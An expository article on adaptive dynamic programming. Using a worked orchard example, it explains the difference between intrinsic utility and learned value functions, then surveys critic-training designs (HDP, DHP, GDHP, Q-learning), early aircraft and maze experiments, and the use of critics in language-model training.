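# Learned value functions as short-term proxies for long-run goals in adaptive dynamic programming

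## What are the intrinsic utility and the strategic value function, and why are they kept apart?

Adaptive dynamic programming (ADP), also called approximate dynamic programming, is a family of methods for teaching machines to make long sequences of decisions under uncertainty. In tasks such as landing an aircraft, playing backgammon or running a power grid, the action with the best immediate result may lead to a bad situation later. ADP handles this with two functions. The intrinsic utility, U, scores what happens at each step, and the goal is to maximize its long-run total. The strategic value function, J, scores the present situation by how much U the decision-maker can expect from there onward. A decision-maker who knew J exactly could choose well over the long run by looking only one step ahead. In large problems nobody knows J exactly, so a neural network or other trained function estimates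 it, and the decision-maker uses the estimate instead.

Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming in the early 1950s as an exact method for planning over time. Control engineers, operations researchers and computer scientists later built approximate versions, which most computer scientists call reinforcement learning, with U as the reward. The vocabulary of U and J owes much to Paul Werbos, an engineer who worked at the US National Science Foundation. In *Stable Adaptive Control Using New Critic Designs*, Werbos traces his own part in the field's history to his 1968 paper, which proposed that a machine could learn from rewards by approximating dynamic programming. He credits Bernard Widrow's 1973 work for the word "critic", meaning the trained function that estimates J.

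J therefore serves as a short-term measure of progress toward a long-run goal. A learned J can be wrong, but what counts as wrong depends on what the two functions are.

### An orchard, and the parts of a decision problem

A farmer owns a young orchard. She can cut it down now and sell the timber for 10, leaving land that is worth nothing. Or she can wait a year, earning nothing while the trees mature, and then earn 3 a year forever.

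The state is the description of the situation used to make decisions and predictions. This example has three states: young orchard, mature orchard and bare land. In the young orchard, the farmer can fell the trees or wait. In the mature orchard she picks the fruit, and on bare land there is nothing to do. A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every state, such as "wait while the trees are young, pick when they are mature". U is the money she earns: 10 for felling, 0 for waiting, 3 for a harvest and 0 for bare land.

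Money next year is worth less to her than money today. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, expresses how much less: one unit of utility a year from now counts as γ today, one unit two years from now as γ², and so on. An interest rate r gives γ = 1/(1+r), so γ = 0.9 corresponds to a rate of about 11 per cent. Discounting also keeps an endless stream of harvests from adding up to infinity. With γ = 0.9, a mature orchard is worth

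3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 3 + … = 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30.

So J(mature) = 30. If the farmer waits, she earns nothing this year and owns a mature orchard next year, so waiting is worth 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27 today. Felling is worth 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10. Waiting is the better option, so J(young) = 27. A farmer who looked only at this year's U would fell the trees and end up 17 worse off.

The example is easy partly because the farmer can see which state she is in. If trees with diseased roots looked healthy from above ground, a single value for "trees standing" would blend two very different futures, however carefully she estimated it. Werbos (2014), in *From ADP to the Brain*, warns that when part of the state is hidden, a value function of the raw observations can be "grossly suboptimal". He proposes giving the critic a condensed summary of how probable each hidden condition is. In the orchard, J would then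 depend on both the look of the trees and the farmer's estimate of the chance of disease.

### The Bellman equation and what it guarantees

The arithmetic for the young orchard is one case of a general rule, the Bellman equation:

J(x) = max over u of E[ U(x,u) + γJ(x′) ].

Here x is the present state, u is an action, x′ is the next state, and E is the expected value, the probability-weighted average over possible outcomes. The value of a state is the most that any available action can be expected to yield, counting what it earns now plus the discounted value of the next state.

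This follows from the definition of J(x) as the largest expected discounted total of U that any policy can achieve from x. Every plan consists of a first action and a continuation. The first action u earns U(x,u) and leads to x′, where the best continuation is worth J(x′), or γJ(x′) when discounted to the present. The best plan that starts with u is therefore worth E[U(x,u) + γJ(x′)], and the best plan overall starts with the u that maximizes this value.

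The theorem that gives the equation its practical importance runs the other way. If a decision-maker has the J that satisfies the equation, and in each state takes the action that maximises U now plus discounted J of the next state, the resulting policy maximises the long-run total of U. To see this, write out the equation for such a policy and then replace the J on the right-hand side by the equation for the next state, and again for the state after that:

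J(x₀) = E[U₀ + γJ(x₁)] = E[U₀ + γU₁ + γ²J(x₂)] = …

After n replacements, the right-hand side is n steps of actual discounted utility plus a remainder, γⁿ times the expected J of the state reached by then. If γ is below 1 and U is bounded, the remainder goes to zero as n grows, so J(x₀) equals the discounted total utility that the policy collects. A policy that departs from the rule can only match or lose value at each step, so none does better.

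In a 1995 paper on what he calls brain-like intelligent control, Werbos describes the effect as turning a hard problem of optimising over many time intervals into "a straightforward problem in short-term maximization". That is a fair description, except that the difficulty has moved into finding J. The theorem's guarantee also applies only when J is exact rather than approximate, the state contains everything relevant, and the expectations about what each action leads to are correct.

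Both terms in the sum matter. *Values, Goals and Utility in an Engineering-Based Theory of Mammalian Intelligence* (Werbos, 1997) shortens the rule to picking the action with the highest expected J at the next step. This works there because U depends only on the present state, so every action earns the same now. The farmer can't use the shortened rule because her immediate payoff depends on whether she fells the orchard. If timber prices rose until felling paid 40, she ought to fell (40 against 27), but under the shortened rule she would wait, because a mature orchard is valued at 30 and bare land at 0.

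Control engineers often minimise cost instead of maximising utility. In his survey *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, Bertsekas defines the best decision as the one that minimises the cost now plus the "cost-to-go", the optimal cost of all the remaining stages. This is the same equation with U replaced by minus the cost. His argument for the cost-to-go also explains the need for J. The immediate cost cannot rank decisions by itself, because decisions also lead to different states, some more desirable than others. His example is the position evaluator of a chess program, which scores each position on features such as material, the mobility of the pieces and the safety of the king. None of these features is the goal of the game, and a program that used material as its U would capture a queen even if that allowed its opponent to checkmate it.

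Readers who go to the original papers will find the discount in different places. *Stable Adaptive Control Using New Critic Designs* applies it to the next state's J alone, as in the equation above. Werbos, in *Using ADP to Understand and Replicate Brain Intelligence*, divides the whole bracket by 1+r, so that even this year's utility shrinks. On that convention the mature orchard is worth 27, waiting 24.3 and felling 9. Every figure is 0.9 times its counterpart above, and since a common factor cannot change which option is larger, the farmer's decision stays the same. The 1995 paper states the theorem with no discount at all, which is harmless for a task that ends but leaves the orchard's harvests with no finite total. (Werbos's more general version subtracts the average utility per step, which repairs this.)

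### Where the numbers in U come from

All of this involves adding and averaging utilities, and it is not obvious that anyone's preferences support such arithmetic. Werbos traces the justification to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory in the 1940s. He says they put the ideas of the British utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill into mathematical form.

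According to Werbos, most economists before their work held that preferences form only a ranking. An experimenter could show that people prefer steak to hamburger and hamburger to nothing, but it seemed meaningless to say that the gap between hamburger and nothing is larger than the gap between steak and hamburger. Gambles make such comparisons meaningful. Suppose someone can choose between a guaranteed hamburger and a coin flip between steak and nothing. If she takes the hamburger, its utility to her is above one half on a scale where nothing is 0 and steak is 1. The experimenter can find its value by varying the odds until she is indifferent between the hamburger and the gamble. A utility function that measures gaps in this way is called cardinal, while one that only ranks options is called ordinal.

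The orchard shows why ADP needs cardinal utility. Among single-year outcomes, felling ranks first, a harvest second and an idle year last. If felling were worth 100 instead of 10, this ranking would stay the same, but felling would now beat waiting by 100 to 27. The decision therefore depends on the sizes of the yearly utilities as well as their ranking. In a problem without end, only two changes to U are always harmless. Multiplying U by a positive constant multiplies J by the same constant, and adding the same amount to U at every step in every state raises J everywhere by that amount divided by 1 − γ.

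Von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument concerns gambles. Dynamic programming further assumes that utilities add across years at a constant discount. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a paper on designing the best program for a given computer, defines U less restrictively, on entire histories of the world, so the order of events or the overall pattern of a life could matter in ways that a sum over steps would miss. Such a goal fits the Bellman equation only if the state records enough of the past for each step to have its own score.

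Utility in this sense is also broader than usefulness or money. In the 1997 chapter, Werbos stresses that it evaluates the overall state of the world, as the organism represents it, rather than the usefulness of an object. For an engineer, it can combine many measures, and in the 1995 paper he lists energy use, cost, pollution and depreciation alongside the error in following a planned path.

### Werbos's picture: a motivational system and a critic

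Werbos thought that the mammalian brain also works on this plan, and the 1997 chapter describes where U and J would fit in it. The intelligent part of the brain builds a representation of the current state of the world, R. A separate part, the Primary Motivational System, supplies U(R). The intelligent part has to find actions that maximise U over the long-term future. It also contains a Critic network that learns J(R), which Werbos calls "a kind of immediate strategic assessment" of the situation.

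The Primary Motivational System includes fixed circuits in the hypothalamus and epithalamus, deep brain regions that respond to simple variables such as blood sugar and pain. Werbos also places some complex social responses there, such as a young animal's early attachment to its parent (imprinting). The Critic, which he associates with the limbic system, learns what else feels good or bad. For example, an infant doesn't have to learn that hunger is unpleasant, but it does learn to brighten at the sound of the cupboard where food is kept. Werbos therefore divides the study of values into two questions: how the motivational system works and where the basic needs come from, and how the Critic works and where "our learned hopes and fears and preferences" come from.

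Psychologists have long studied this second kind of value as secondary reinforcement. B. F. Skinner, the American behaviourist, explained animal behaviour by rewards and punishments. Food is a primary reinforcer because a hungry rat will repeat whatever produced it, with no previous training. If a click always comes just before the food, the click begins to strengthen behaviour too, and the rat will work to hear it. The click is then a secondary reinforcer, which works only because food usually follows it. If the food stops coming, the click eventually loses its effect. Werbos suggests that Skinner's secondary reinforcement system is one way of talking about a Critic network. He adds that Skinner and von Neumann differed greatly in philosophy, although their ideas ended up in the same mathematics.

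The comparison is good on the point that matters most here, which is that J gets its values from U, as the click gets its power from food. It is looser in another respect, because the rat seems to treat the click as a small reward, whereas nobody receives J as a reward in the Bellman equation. A farmer with a mature orchard receives 3 this year, while the 30 summarises this harvest and all later ones. Crediting her with 30 every year would count the same apples repeatedly.

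Werbos presents the neuroscience as an unfinished hypothesis, and compares the theory to the line drawing an artist makes before starting on the oil painting. The distinction between U and J follows from the equation, so it holds whatever the limbic system turns out to do. Werbos claims that people and animals learn to do better over time within the limits of their computing power, not that they are perfect maximisers.

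Werbos argues that when people speak of a particular goal or intention, they usually mean a subgoal, something tactical that they expect to bring better results later. The farmer's goal of getting the trees through the winter belongs to J, the strategic value function, and she would drop it as soon as she learned the trees were dying anyway.

### Why keep two functions?

Although J already takes account of every future payoff, there are reasons to keep U once the critic has learned. The first reason is that the two have different sources. A user, a designer or (in an animal) evolution supplies U. J follows from U, the dynamics (how states follow from actions), the policy that will choose the later actions, and the discount factor, so a change to any of these four changes J.

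The orchard makes this concrete. In each row below, one thing differs from the original problem.

| What is different | J(mature) | Value of waiting | Value of felling | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 27 | 10 | wait |
| U: a harvest earns 1 instead of 3 | 10 | 9 | 10 | fell |
| Dynamics: after each harvest, blight kills the orchard with probability 0.1 | 15.8 | 14.2 | 10 | wait |
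| Policy: a tenant picks only half of each crop | 15 | 13.5 | 10 | wait |
| Discount: γ = 0.5 instead of 0.9 | 6 | 3 | 10 | fell |

The rewards differ only in the second row. In the blight row, the farmer's goals and the price of apples are unchanged, but the value of a mature orchard has roughly halved. An observer who saw only the new J could not tell whether the price had fallen or a disease had arrived. To recover U, the observer would also need to know the dynamics, the policy and the discount, because U is today's J minus the discounted J of tomorrow (30 − 27 = 3 for a mature orchard in the first row).

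The tenant's row calls for a distinction that the literature often leaves to context. The J in the Bellman equation belongs to the best policy. Any other policy π has a value function too, usually written with π as a superscript, which gives the discounted U to expect if π makes all the decisions. For a fixed policy there is nothing to maximise, and the equation becomes a simple sum. Werbos writes it in the 1997 chapter with a matrix M that holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. With the discount put in,

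J = U + γMU + γ²M²U + …,

where the first term is utility now, the second the utility expected at the next step, and so on. For the policy of waiting and then picking, MU is 3 for both the young and the mature orchard, and the series gives 27 and 30 again.

Keeping the two apart also lets a designer state the goal in one short formula and leave the strategy to the learning system. *Adaptive Critic Design for Intelligent Steering and Speed Control*, by Lendaris, Schultz and Shannon, describes a steering controller for a simulated car, built at Portland State University. Its U is minus a weighted sum of the squares of four quantities: the car's sideways distance from where it should be, the rate at which that distance changes, the error in speed, and the rate at which the speed error changes. The designer chooses the weights by judging how much each term matters, and does not have to specify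 when to turn the wheel. When the engineers wanted a more aggressive controller, they changed the weight on one rate term in U and trained again, which produced new strategic values and a new steering policy. The new controller changed lanes faster and overshot slightly. The trained critic alone would not have given them a single number to adjust for this purpose.

Using the immediate score in place of J causes a familiar problem in control engineering. Werbos observes that conventional adaptive controllers generally minimise the tracking error (the gap between where the system is and where it should be) just one time step ahead. This commonly leads to instability in the many real plants that respond late or move the wrong way at first. Similarly, someone using a shower with a long pipe who reacts only to the current water temperature turns the tap too far, and then too far back.

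The repair can be small. In a common form of the conventional design, the controller minimises eᵀe, the sum of the squared errors at the next step, where e is the list of gaps. Werbos shows that for linear systems one of the standard ADP designs has the same overall structure but minimises eᵀCe, where C is a matrix of learned critic weights. The two designs are the same when C is the identity matrix. A well-learned C gives more weight to errors that will cause further errors and less to those that will die out on their own. C contains all the strategic information, so the squared error that the engineer cares about keeps its original form. Much of the paper is about how the learning process can fail to find the right C.

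Keeping the two functions separate also makes U the standard for judging J. If J disagrees with the long-run total of U, J is wrong, because J is correct only to the extent that it matches that total. Werbos makes the same point about people in the 1997 chapter, where he says that better understanding can supersede what experience has taught us to value, but not the Primary Motivational System. A particular U may still not capture what its author really wanted, and Werbos notes that the motivational system often relies on simple indicators of things that are harder to measure. Even a perfect J would not correct this problem, because it lies in the choice of U.

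### Words that shift between authors

Different research groups have named these quantities independently, and some names collide.

| | Werbos | Lendaris and colleagues | Bertsekas | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | utility | primary utility | cost per stage (sign reversed) | reward |
| J | secondary or strategic utility | secondary utility, performance measure | optimal cost-to-go | value function |

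"Performance measure" is the most confusing of these terms because it is used for both J and U. In the steering paper it means J. But in the 1997 chapter Werbos describes U as a global measure of "success" or "performance", and *A 3-Brain Architecture for Brain-Like Intelligence* describes a monitor that evaluates a system's "performance or 'utility' (U)". *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* likewise introduces its external utility function under the heading of performance measures. An examiner judging a finished agent wants to measure what it achieved, which is the accumulated U. A decision-maker partway through needs a performance measure in a second sense, which is any quantity that someone consults in the short run to judge progress toward a long-run goal. In this sense J is the performance measure, and U defines the goal.

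The word "intrinsic" is more confusing, because a neighbouring field uses it for nearly the opposite thing. Researchers on curiosity give a learning system an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states or for being surprised, so that it explores. They call this bonus the intrinsic reward and the reward of the task itself the extrinsic reward. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022), for example, writes the reward at each step as the sum of an extrinsic part and an intrinsic part, and distinguishes the discounted total of the task reward from the discounted total of both together. Intrinsic utility in ADP corresponds to the extrinsic part, since it measures what counts as good in itself, before any aid to learning is added. The best policy for the combined reward need not be the best for the task. If the farmer received a novelty bonus of 20 for felling her first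 orchard, felling would total 30 and beat waiting at 27, although felling is worth only 10 on U alone. The same paper uses J for the overall score of a policy, averaged over starting states, and V for the function of the state that ADP engineers call J.

Notation for the learned value function also varies. Werbos writes J for the true function, J with a hat for the estimate, and J* for the target toward which training moves the estimate. Bertsekas writes J* for the true optimum and J with a tilde for the approximation, which he calls a scoring function. A reader who applies Bertsekas's meaning of J* to Werbos will mistake a training target, computed partly from estimates, for the exact answer.

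The trained function is called the critic, whatever its internal construction. The greedy choice is the action that maximises the current U plus the critic's discounted estimate for the next state. This choice is optimal when the critic is exact, and otherwise its quality is limited by the critic's accuracy. Most training methods use bootstrapping, which means they move the critic toward a target that includes its own estimate for a later state.

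A critic can be wrong in two senses. The value error is the difference between the critic's estimate and the true J. Engineers would like to know this error but usually cannot compute it because, as *Neural network design for J function approximation in dynamic programming* points out, nobody knows the J function in true ADP. The Bellman error is the amount by which the critic's estimates fail to satisfy the Bellman equation, and engineers can estimate it from experience or a model without knowing J. The two errors can differ greatly. Suppose a critic values the mature orchard at 20 when the true figure is 30. The value error is 10. The right-hand side of the Bellman equation, computed with the critic's estimate, is 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21, so the Bellman error is only 1.

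## How does a system learn its strategic value function?

The farmer could work out J by hand because her orchard has only three states. Exact dynamic programming stores a value for every state and computes it from the values of the states that can follow, so the work grows with the number of states. Each added variable multiplies that number. With 30 variables that can each take 10 values, a table of J needs 10³⁰ entries, as *Neural network design for J function approximation in dynamic programming* points out. At a billion entries a second, filling in the table once would take about 30 trillion years.

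Exact dynamic programming suffers from what Bellman called the "curse of dimensionality", as Barto, Sutton and Watkins recall in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*. Powell (2009) counts three such curses in *Approximate Dynamic Programming*. The state may have many variables, the random events may be too complicated to average over, and the decision may be a long list of numbers, such as how much of each of a thousand products to order. Exact dynamic programming also requires a complete model of the task in advance. Prokhorov and Wunsch (1997) observe in *Adaptive Critic Designs* that it cannot control anything in real time, because it works backwards from the final step.

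ADP methods replace the table with a critic that has far fewer adjustable weights than the problem has states. Most of them work forwards in time, correcting the critic's estimates for the states that come up. This avoids the loop over all states, but the designer has to find a suitable form for the critic and a reliable way to train it. Powell warns that simple versions generally don't work, even on simple problems.

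### Building up J from zero

Most training methods approximate a procedure that starts with J = 0 for every state. Each sweep replaces every state's estimate with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, computed from the previous estimates. For the mature orchard, the first sweep gives 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 3, the second gives 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7, and so on.

| Sweeps completed | J(mature) | Value of waiting | Value of felling | Greedy choice |
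|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | fell |
| 1 | 3 | 2.70 | 10 | fell |
| 2 | 5.70 | 5.13 | 10 | fell |
| 3 | 8.13 | 7.32 | 10 | fell |
| 4 | 10.32 | 9.29 | 10 | fell |
| 5 | 12.29 | 11.06 | 10 | wait |

Each sweep adds one more harvest to the estimate. The greedy choice switches from felling to waiting only after the fifth sweep, when J(mature) is still less than half its true value of 30. Further sweeps bring the estimate closer to 30 but don't change the decision. Each sweep removes a tenth of the remaining error, so it takes 33 sweeps in total to come within 1 of the true value.

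The sweeps update the estimated value of a mature orchard whether or not the farmer owns one. If she learned only from her own experience and always made the greedy choice, she would fell the trees in the first year and never see a harvest. More generally, Powell writes that pessimistic estimates keep a system from visiting the states whose values it needs to correct. The system therefore needs a mechanism that makes it visit states just to learn what they are worth.

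### Heuristic dynamic programming

The simplest way to train a critic on this principle is heuristic dynamic programming (HDP), which Werbos first published in 1977. The system records the present state x, acts, receives U and observes the next state x′. It then computes a target, U + γĴ(x′), where Ĵ is the critic's estimate, and adjusts the critic's weights W so that Ĵ(x) moves toward the target:

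W ← W + α [U + γĴ(x′) − Ĵ(x)] ∂Ĵ(x)/∂W.

The bracketed term is the gap between the target and the current estimate. The derivative after it measures how much each weight affects the estimate, and the step size α determines how far the weights move. In a neural network, backpropagation computes the derivatives by working backwards from the output to the inputs. For the critic that values the mature orchard at 20, the target is 21, so moving halfway there gives a new estimate of 20.5.

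Computer scientists call this rule temporal-difference (TD) learning, the name Richard Sutton gave it in 1988. The earliest use Barto and colleagues know of is Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program. They credit Werbos with first proposing such methods as a form of dynamic programming. Werbos regards the classic TD method as essentially a special case of HDP.

Instead of bootstrapping, the system could wait and use the total utility it actually collects, but in an endless task it would wait forever. Barto and colleagues describe a compromise in which the system adds up n steps of actual utility and uses the critic's estimate for everything after that. For the farmer whose critic estimates 20, three harvests give a target of 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + 0.729 × 20 = 22.71, closer to the true 30 than the one-step target of 21. The critic's estimate, along with any error in it, is now multiplied by 0.729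 instead of 0.9.

Chance affects longer targets more, so they aren't always better. A single run of harvests might include a freak storm, whereas the critic's estimate averages over many past runs. Sutton showed that a target that combines a few real steps with an estimate often predicts the expected total better than the actual total from one run does. His TD(λ) method blends targets of different lengths. Setting λ = 0 gives the one-step target, and λ = 1 gives the total from the whole run.

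When a task rarely gives feedback, the critic can judge moves before that feedback arrives. In a 1983 experiment by Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson, a controller had to balance a pole on a moving cart, and its only training signal came when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of its track. That signal arrives long after the mistake that led to the failure. As the critic learns which positions tend to precede a failure, it can mark a move as bad as soon as the move puts the pole in one of them.

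### How the Critic, Model and Action networks train one another

The farmer can compare every option because there are only three states and two actions. A controller that sets an aircraft's elevator angle has infinitely many options, so engineers train a second network, the Action network, to produce a good action directly. In the design that Werbos associates with the brain, a third network, the Model, predicts the next state from the current state and action.

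The Action network has no teacher to supply the correct angle. Instead, the designer asks how a slightly different angle would change the result. The Model gives the effect of the angle on the next state, and the critic gives the effect of the next state on J. Multiplying the two effects, and adding any direct effect of the action on U, gives the slope

∂U/∂u + γ Σₖ (∂Ĵ/∂x′ₖ)(∂x′ₖ/∂u),

where the sum runs over the variables of the next state. If the slope is positive, a slightly larger u would be better, and training shifts the Action network's weights accordingly. Backpropagation carries out the whole calculation by passing derivatives from the critic through the Model to the Action network.

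Prokhorov and Wunsch train the Model first, then alternate between training the critic and the Action network. They hold the Action network's weights fixed while the critic trains, so the critic learns the value of one particular policy. They then fix the critic and train the Action network toward actions that the critic rates more highly. This changes the policy, so the critic must learn again. They recommend starting with an Action network that already keeps the plant stable, because an aircraft that crashes produces little useful training data. In their experience, Model errors of up to 20 per cent were tolerable.

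Designers can also extend the system's time horizon gradually. According to *A 3-Brain Architecture for Brain-Like Intelligence*, they commonly start with a very high or even infinite interest rate and slowly lower it to the rate the user wants. At an infinite rate, γ = 0 and J reduces to immediate utility. The critic learns this easy function first, then learns to account for more future utility as γ rises.

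### Learning prices instead of values

The Action network's slope formula uses only the derivatives of J. HDP trains the critic on the level of J and then differentiates the trained function, so the derivatives can be badly wrong even when the levels are nearly right. Suppose the farmer may own any number of hectares h of mature orchard, so that the true J is 30h, and a critic has learned 30h + 0.5 sin(100h). Its value is never off by more than 0.5, but its slope swings between −20 and 80. Where the slope is negative, the critic assigns a lower value to a slightly larger orchard.

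Dual heuristic programming (DHP) trains the critic to output the derivatives directly, one for each state variable. Werbos compares them to prices in microeconomic theory. In the orchard example, the derivative is 30, which is the most the farmer should pay for another hectare of mature trees. It is the discounted value today of all the harvests that the hectare will add.

The training target comes from differentiating the Bellman equation. Let p(x) denote the derivatives of J (papers on DHP write λ, which means something else in TD learning). For a given policy,

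p(x) = dU/dx + γ (dx′/dx)ᵀ p(x′).

The marginal value p of a state variable is what an extra unit adds to utility now, plus the discounted value of what that unit becomes in the next period. Both parts are derivatives, and they must include indirect effects, because changing the state also changes the action the Action network chooses. For the orchard, U = 3h, the area stays constant and the discount factor is 0.9, so p = 3 + 0.9p and p = 30. If a tenth of the trees died each year, a hectare now would leave 0.9 of a hectare next year. Then p = 3 + 0.9 × 0.9p, which gives about 15.8.

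DHP always needs a Model, because the term dx′/dx describes how the current state affects the next one. Each step provides a separate target for every state variable, whereas HDP provides a single number. Werbos developed DHP because he expected HDP to learn too slowly on large problems. Prokhorov and Wunsch argue that, for a given network size and amount of data, estimating the derivatives directly will always be better than estimating them indirectly. They had no proof in 1997 and relied on experiments.

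Prices are less useful for large, discrete choices. To decide between felling and waiting, the farmer has to compare 10 with 27, and the value of a marginal hectare isn't enough to make that comparison. Globalized dual heuristic programming (GDHP) therefore trains the critic on both the level of the value function and its derivatives. Each kind of error has its own learning rate, and setting one of the rates to zero reduces GDHP to HDP or DHP.

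The hard part is computing how each weight affects the slope of the critic's output, which requires second derivatives. Werbos's original version used an additional network for this. Prokhorov and Wunsch worked out explicit formulas and later proposed a simpler critic that outputs both J and its derivatives, sharing most of the weights between them. They believed their 1997 paper described the only working versions of GDHP, but they thought DHP was sufficient for many applications.

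### Critics that take the action as an input

An action-dependent critic is useful when no model of the next state is available. It estimates the value of taking an action in a state, usually written Q(x,u), instead of the value of the state alone. In the orchard, Q(young, fell) = 10 and Q(young, wait) = 27. A farmer who knows these two values can correctly choose to wait, even if she can't predict what state waiting leads to.

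Powell sets out the best-known method of this kind, Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. After taking action u in state x and observing U and x′, the system moves Q(x,u) toward

U + γ max over u′ of Q(x′,u′).

Both U and x′ come from experience, so the update needs no transition probabilities. But the system must learn a larger function, because there are more state-action pairs than states.

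Action-dependent HDP applies the same idea to continuous actions. The critic receives the action as an input, so backpropagation can pass derivatives directly from the critic to the Action network without a Model. Prokhorov and Wunsch classify Q-learning as a special case of action-dependent HDP, although Q-learning's target uses the best next action instead of the one the Action network would choose. The action-dependent form of DHP still needs a Model for its training targets.

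| Design | What the critic estimates | What the Model is for |
|---|---|---|
| HDP | J | training the Action network |
| DHP | derivatives of J | training both networks |
| GDHP | J and its derivatives | training both networks |
| Action-dependent HDP | value of a state and action together | not needed |

Powell describes a related idea from operations research, the post-decision state, which is the state after a decision is made but before the next random event. For a shopkeeper, this is the state after restocking but before the day's demand is known. If the critic estimates the value of these states, the shopkeeper can choose an order without averaging over all possible demands, because the estimate already includes that average. This makes it practical to choose thousands of order quantities at once.

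### The foresight horizon problem

All these designs pass information about the future backwards one step at a time. Werbos shows that, for a fixed policy, n full updates starting from J = U recover the infinite series for J only up to the term in Mⁿ, where M is the matrix of transition probabilities. The estimate therefore reaches only n steps ahead, which he calls the foresight horizon problem. If a step lasts a quarter of a second, as he suggests for the upper part of the mammalian brain, 100 updates of every possible state give 25 seconds of foresight.

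The orchard problem becomes harder in the same way if the farmer uses shorter time steps. Suppose she updates her estimates every month, with γ adjusted to keep the yearly discount at 0.9. The trees still take a year to mature and bear fruit once a year, and the right decision is the same, but she now needs 60 sweeps instead of five before waiting looks better than felling. Prokhorov and Wunsch cite Leemon Baird's related finding that action-dependent HDP trains more slowly as the time step shortens and cannot learn at all in continuous time. Over a very short step, the choice of action barely affects the future, so even a small error in the critic hides the difference between actions.

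Werbos's answer is to make the steps longer. One way uses an identity from matrix algebra, here with the discount included in M:

J = … (I + M⁴)(I + M²)(I + M)U.

Each factor doubles the horizon. For the mature orchard, the calculation starts at 3 and multiplies by 1.9, 1.81 and 1.6561 in turn, giving 5.7, 10.32 and 17.09 for two, four and eight harvests. Two more doublings reach 28.97, which takes 32 rounds of ordinary sweeps. The n-step targets of TD learning also lengthen the horizon, but *A 3-Brain Architecture for Brain-Like Intelligence* points out that they do so only by a constant factor, while repeated doubling compounds.

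The drawback is that matrices covering many steps take a lot of memory and computation. In most large problems, each state leads directly to only a few others, so M consists mainly of zeros and is easy to store and multiply. Over many steps, almost any state can lead to almost any other, so few zeros remain. Werbos therefore prefers to divide the problem into blocks that correspond to tasks. Within each block, a local critic learns how much utility to expect before the block ends and which states are likely to follow it. A single update can then carry value from the end of the block to its beginning, however many steps lie between them.

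For the monthly farmer, the year in which the trees mature would be one block. It yields nothing and ends in a mature orchard, so its value is 0 + 0.9 × J(mature), which she can compute in one step instead of twelve. Good blocks are easy to find in an orchard but much harder for a robot to find in a strange building. Werbos says that the conventional designs also converge eventually, but that his new designs should converge faster. The 1997 chapter supports this with algebra and evidence about the brain, not experiments.

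### Early tests: a landing aircraft and a maze

In his 1995 paper, Werbos ranks critic designs by level and reports how several of them performed on a simulated landing task. Danil Prokhorov and Donald Wunsch, then at Texas Tech University, ran the tests. The controller had to land an aircraft in gusty wind, touching the runway at an acceptable place, speed and angle. The standard task was too easy, because a well-tuned PID controller, a common industrial type that reacts to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change, could solve it without a critic. The engineers then added more noise and shortened the runway by 40 per cent.

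| Controller | Result on the harder task |
|---|---|
| PID, no critic | crashed every time |
| Level 2: action-dependent critic | crashed every time |
| Level 3: a Model helps to train the Action network | crashed 60% of the time |
| Levels 4 and 5: the Model also helps to train the critic, as in DHP | landed 80% of the time |

In two thirds of its crashes, the level 3 system came very close to landing. The figure for levels 4 and 5 comes from a later report, which used stringent landing criteria. The abstract of an earlier case study that also has the main title *Adaptive Critic Designs* (Prokhorov et al., 1995) gives the same ranking, with DHP best of all.

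The 1997 paper by Prokhorov and Wunsch describes a version of the task with the touchdown region shortened by 30 per cent. After training, each controller flew 600 more landings with its weights frozen. Further training did not improve HDP or its action-dependent form, so the advantage of DHP and GDHP does not seem to come from their much longer training. On another simulated plant, which small changes of input easily destabilise, the tracking error was 0.32 with DHP and 0.68 with HDP. Another researcher later got better results from HDP on that plant, but they were still worse than DHP's. The evidence that the more advanced designs perform better is consistent, but it comes mostly from simulations run by people who were developing them.

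A better training target doesn't help if the critic cannot represent J. *Neural network design for J function approximation in dynamic programming*, by Xiaozhong Pang and Werbos, tests whether a network can represent J for a maze. The network receives a map of the obstacles and the goal, and must output J for every clear square. Here, J is the length of the shortest path from that square to the goal. It is hard to compute because one wall can lengthen the route from a square on the far side of the maze.

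Their successful network has a group of five neurons for each square, with the same weights everywhere. Each group exchanges signals with its four neighbours, and the network repeats the calculation up to 20 times before giving an answer. Information can therefore spread across the maze one square at a time, much as value spreads in the orchard's sweeps. The resulting estimates were accurate enough to point a robot in an optimal direction from every square. The feedforward network, which calculates its answer in a single pass, stopped improving after about 80 trials.

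The training method also mattered. Pang and Werbos succeeded with backpropagation through all the repetitions, while a popular shortcut that computes derivatives for only the last repetition failed. The shortcut ignores how changing a weight affects the earlier repetitions. The paper shows with a two-step example that this omission can reverse the sign of a derivative, so training pushes the weight the wrong way.

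The comparison with the feedforward network is weaker than it looks. According to a comment in the program printed with the paper, the feedforward version is the same network limited to one pass. After one pass, a group of neurons has data about its own square and only constants from its neighbours, so training could not have taught it path lengths. A feedforward network with many layers could also pass information across the maze. The experiment also used a single small maze and gave the network the true J as its target, which an ADP system never has. The experiment does establish that a critic needs enough internal calculation steps for information to travel as far as it must.

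### Critics in the training of language models

Developers of large language models now use reinforcement learning to improve how the models reason, and many have stopped using critics. The state here is a question plus the text written so far. An action adds the next token, which is a word or part of one. In mathematics training, U is typically 0 until the answer is complete, and then 1 if it is correct. With no discounting, J for an unfinished answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly.

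In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training method, a critic estimates this probability. The critic is often as large as the language model. Training uses the estimate as a benchmark, making tokens more likely when the outcome is better than the critic predicted. The model doesn't choose tokens by maximising the estimate, as a greedy controller would.

Kazemnejad and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, found that such critics did barely better than chance at comparing alternative next steps in a solution. *VinePPO* replaces the critics with sampling. The model writes several different endings to a half-finished solution, and the fraction that are correct serves as the estimate of J. This is possible because a computer can restart a text from any point, whereas an engineer cannot do the same with a real aircraft in flight. The method outperformed standard PPO on mathematics problems,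 although each estimate requires the model to generate extra text.

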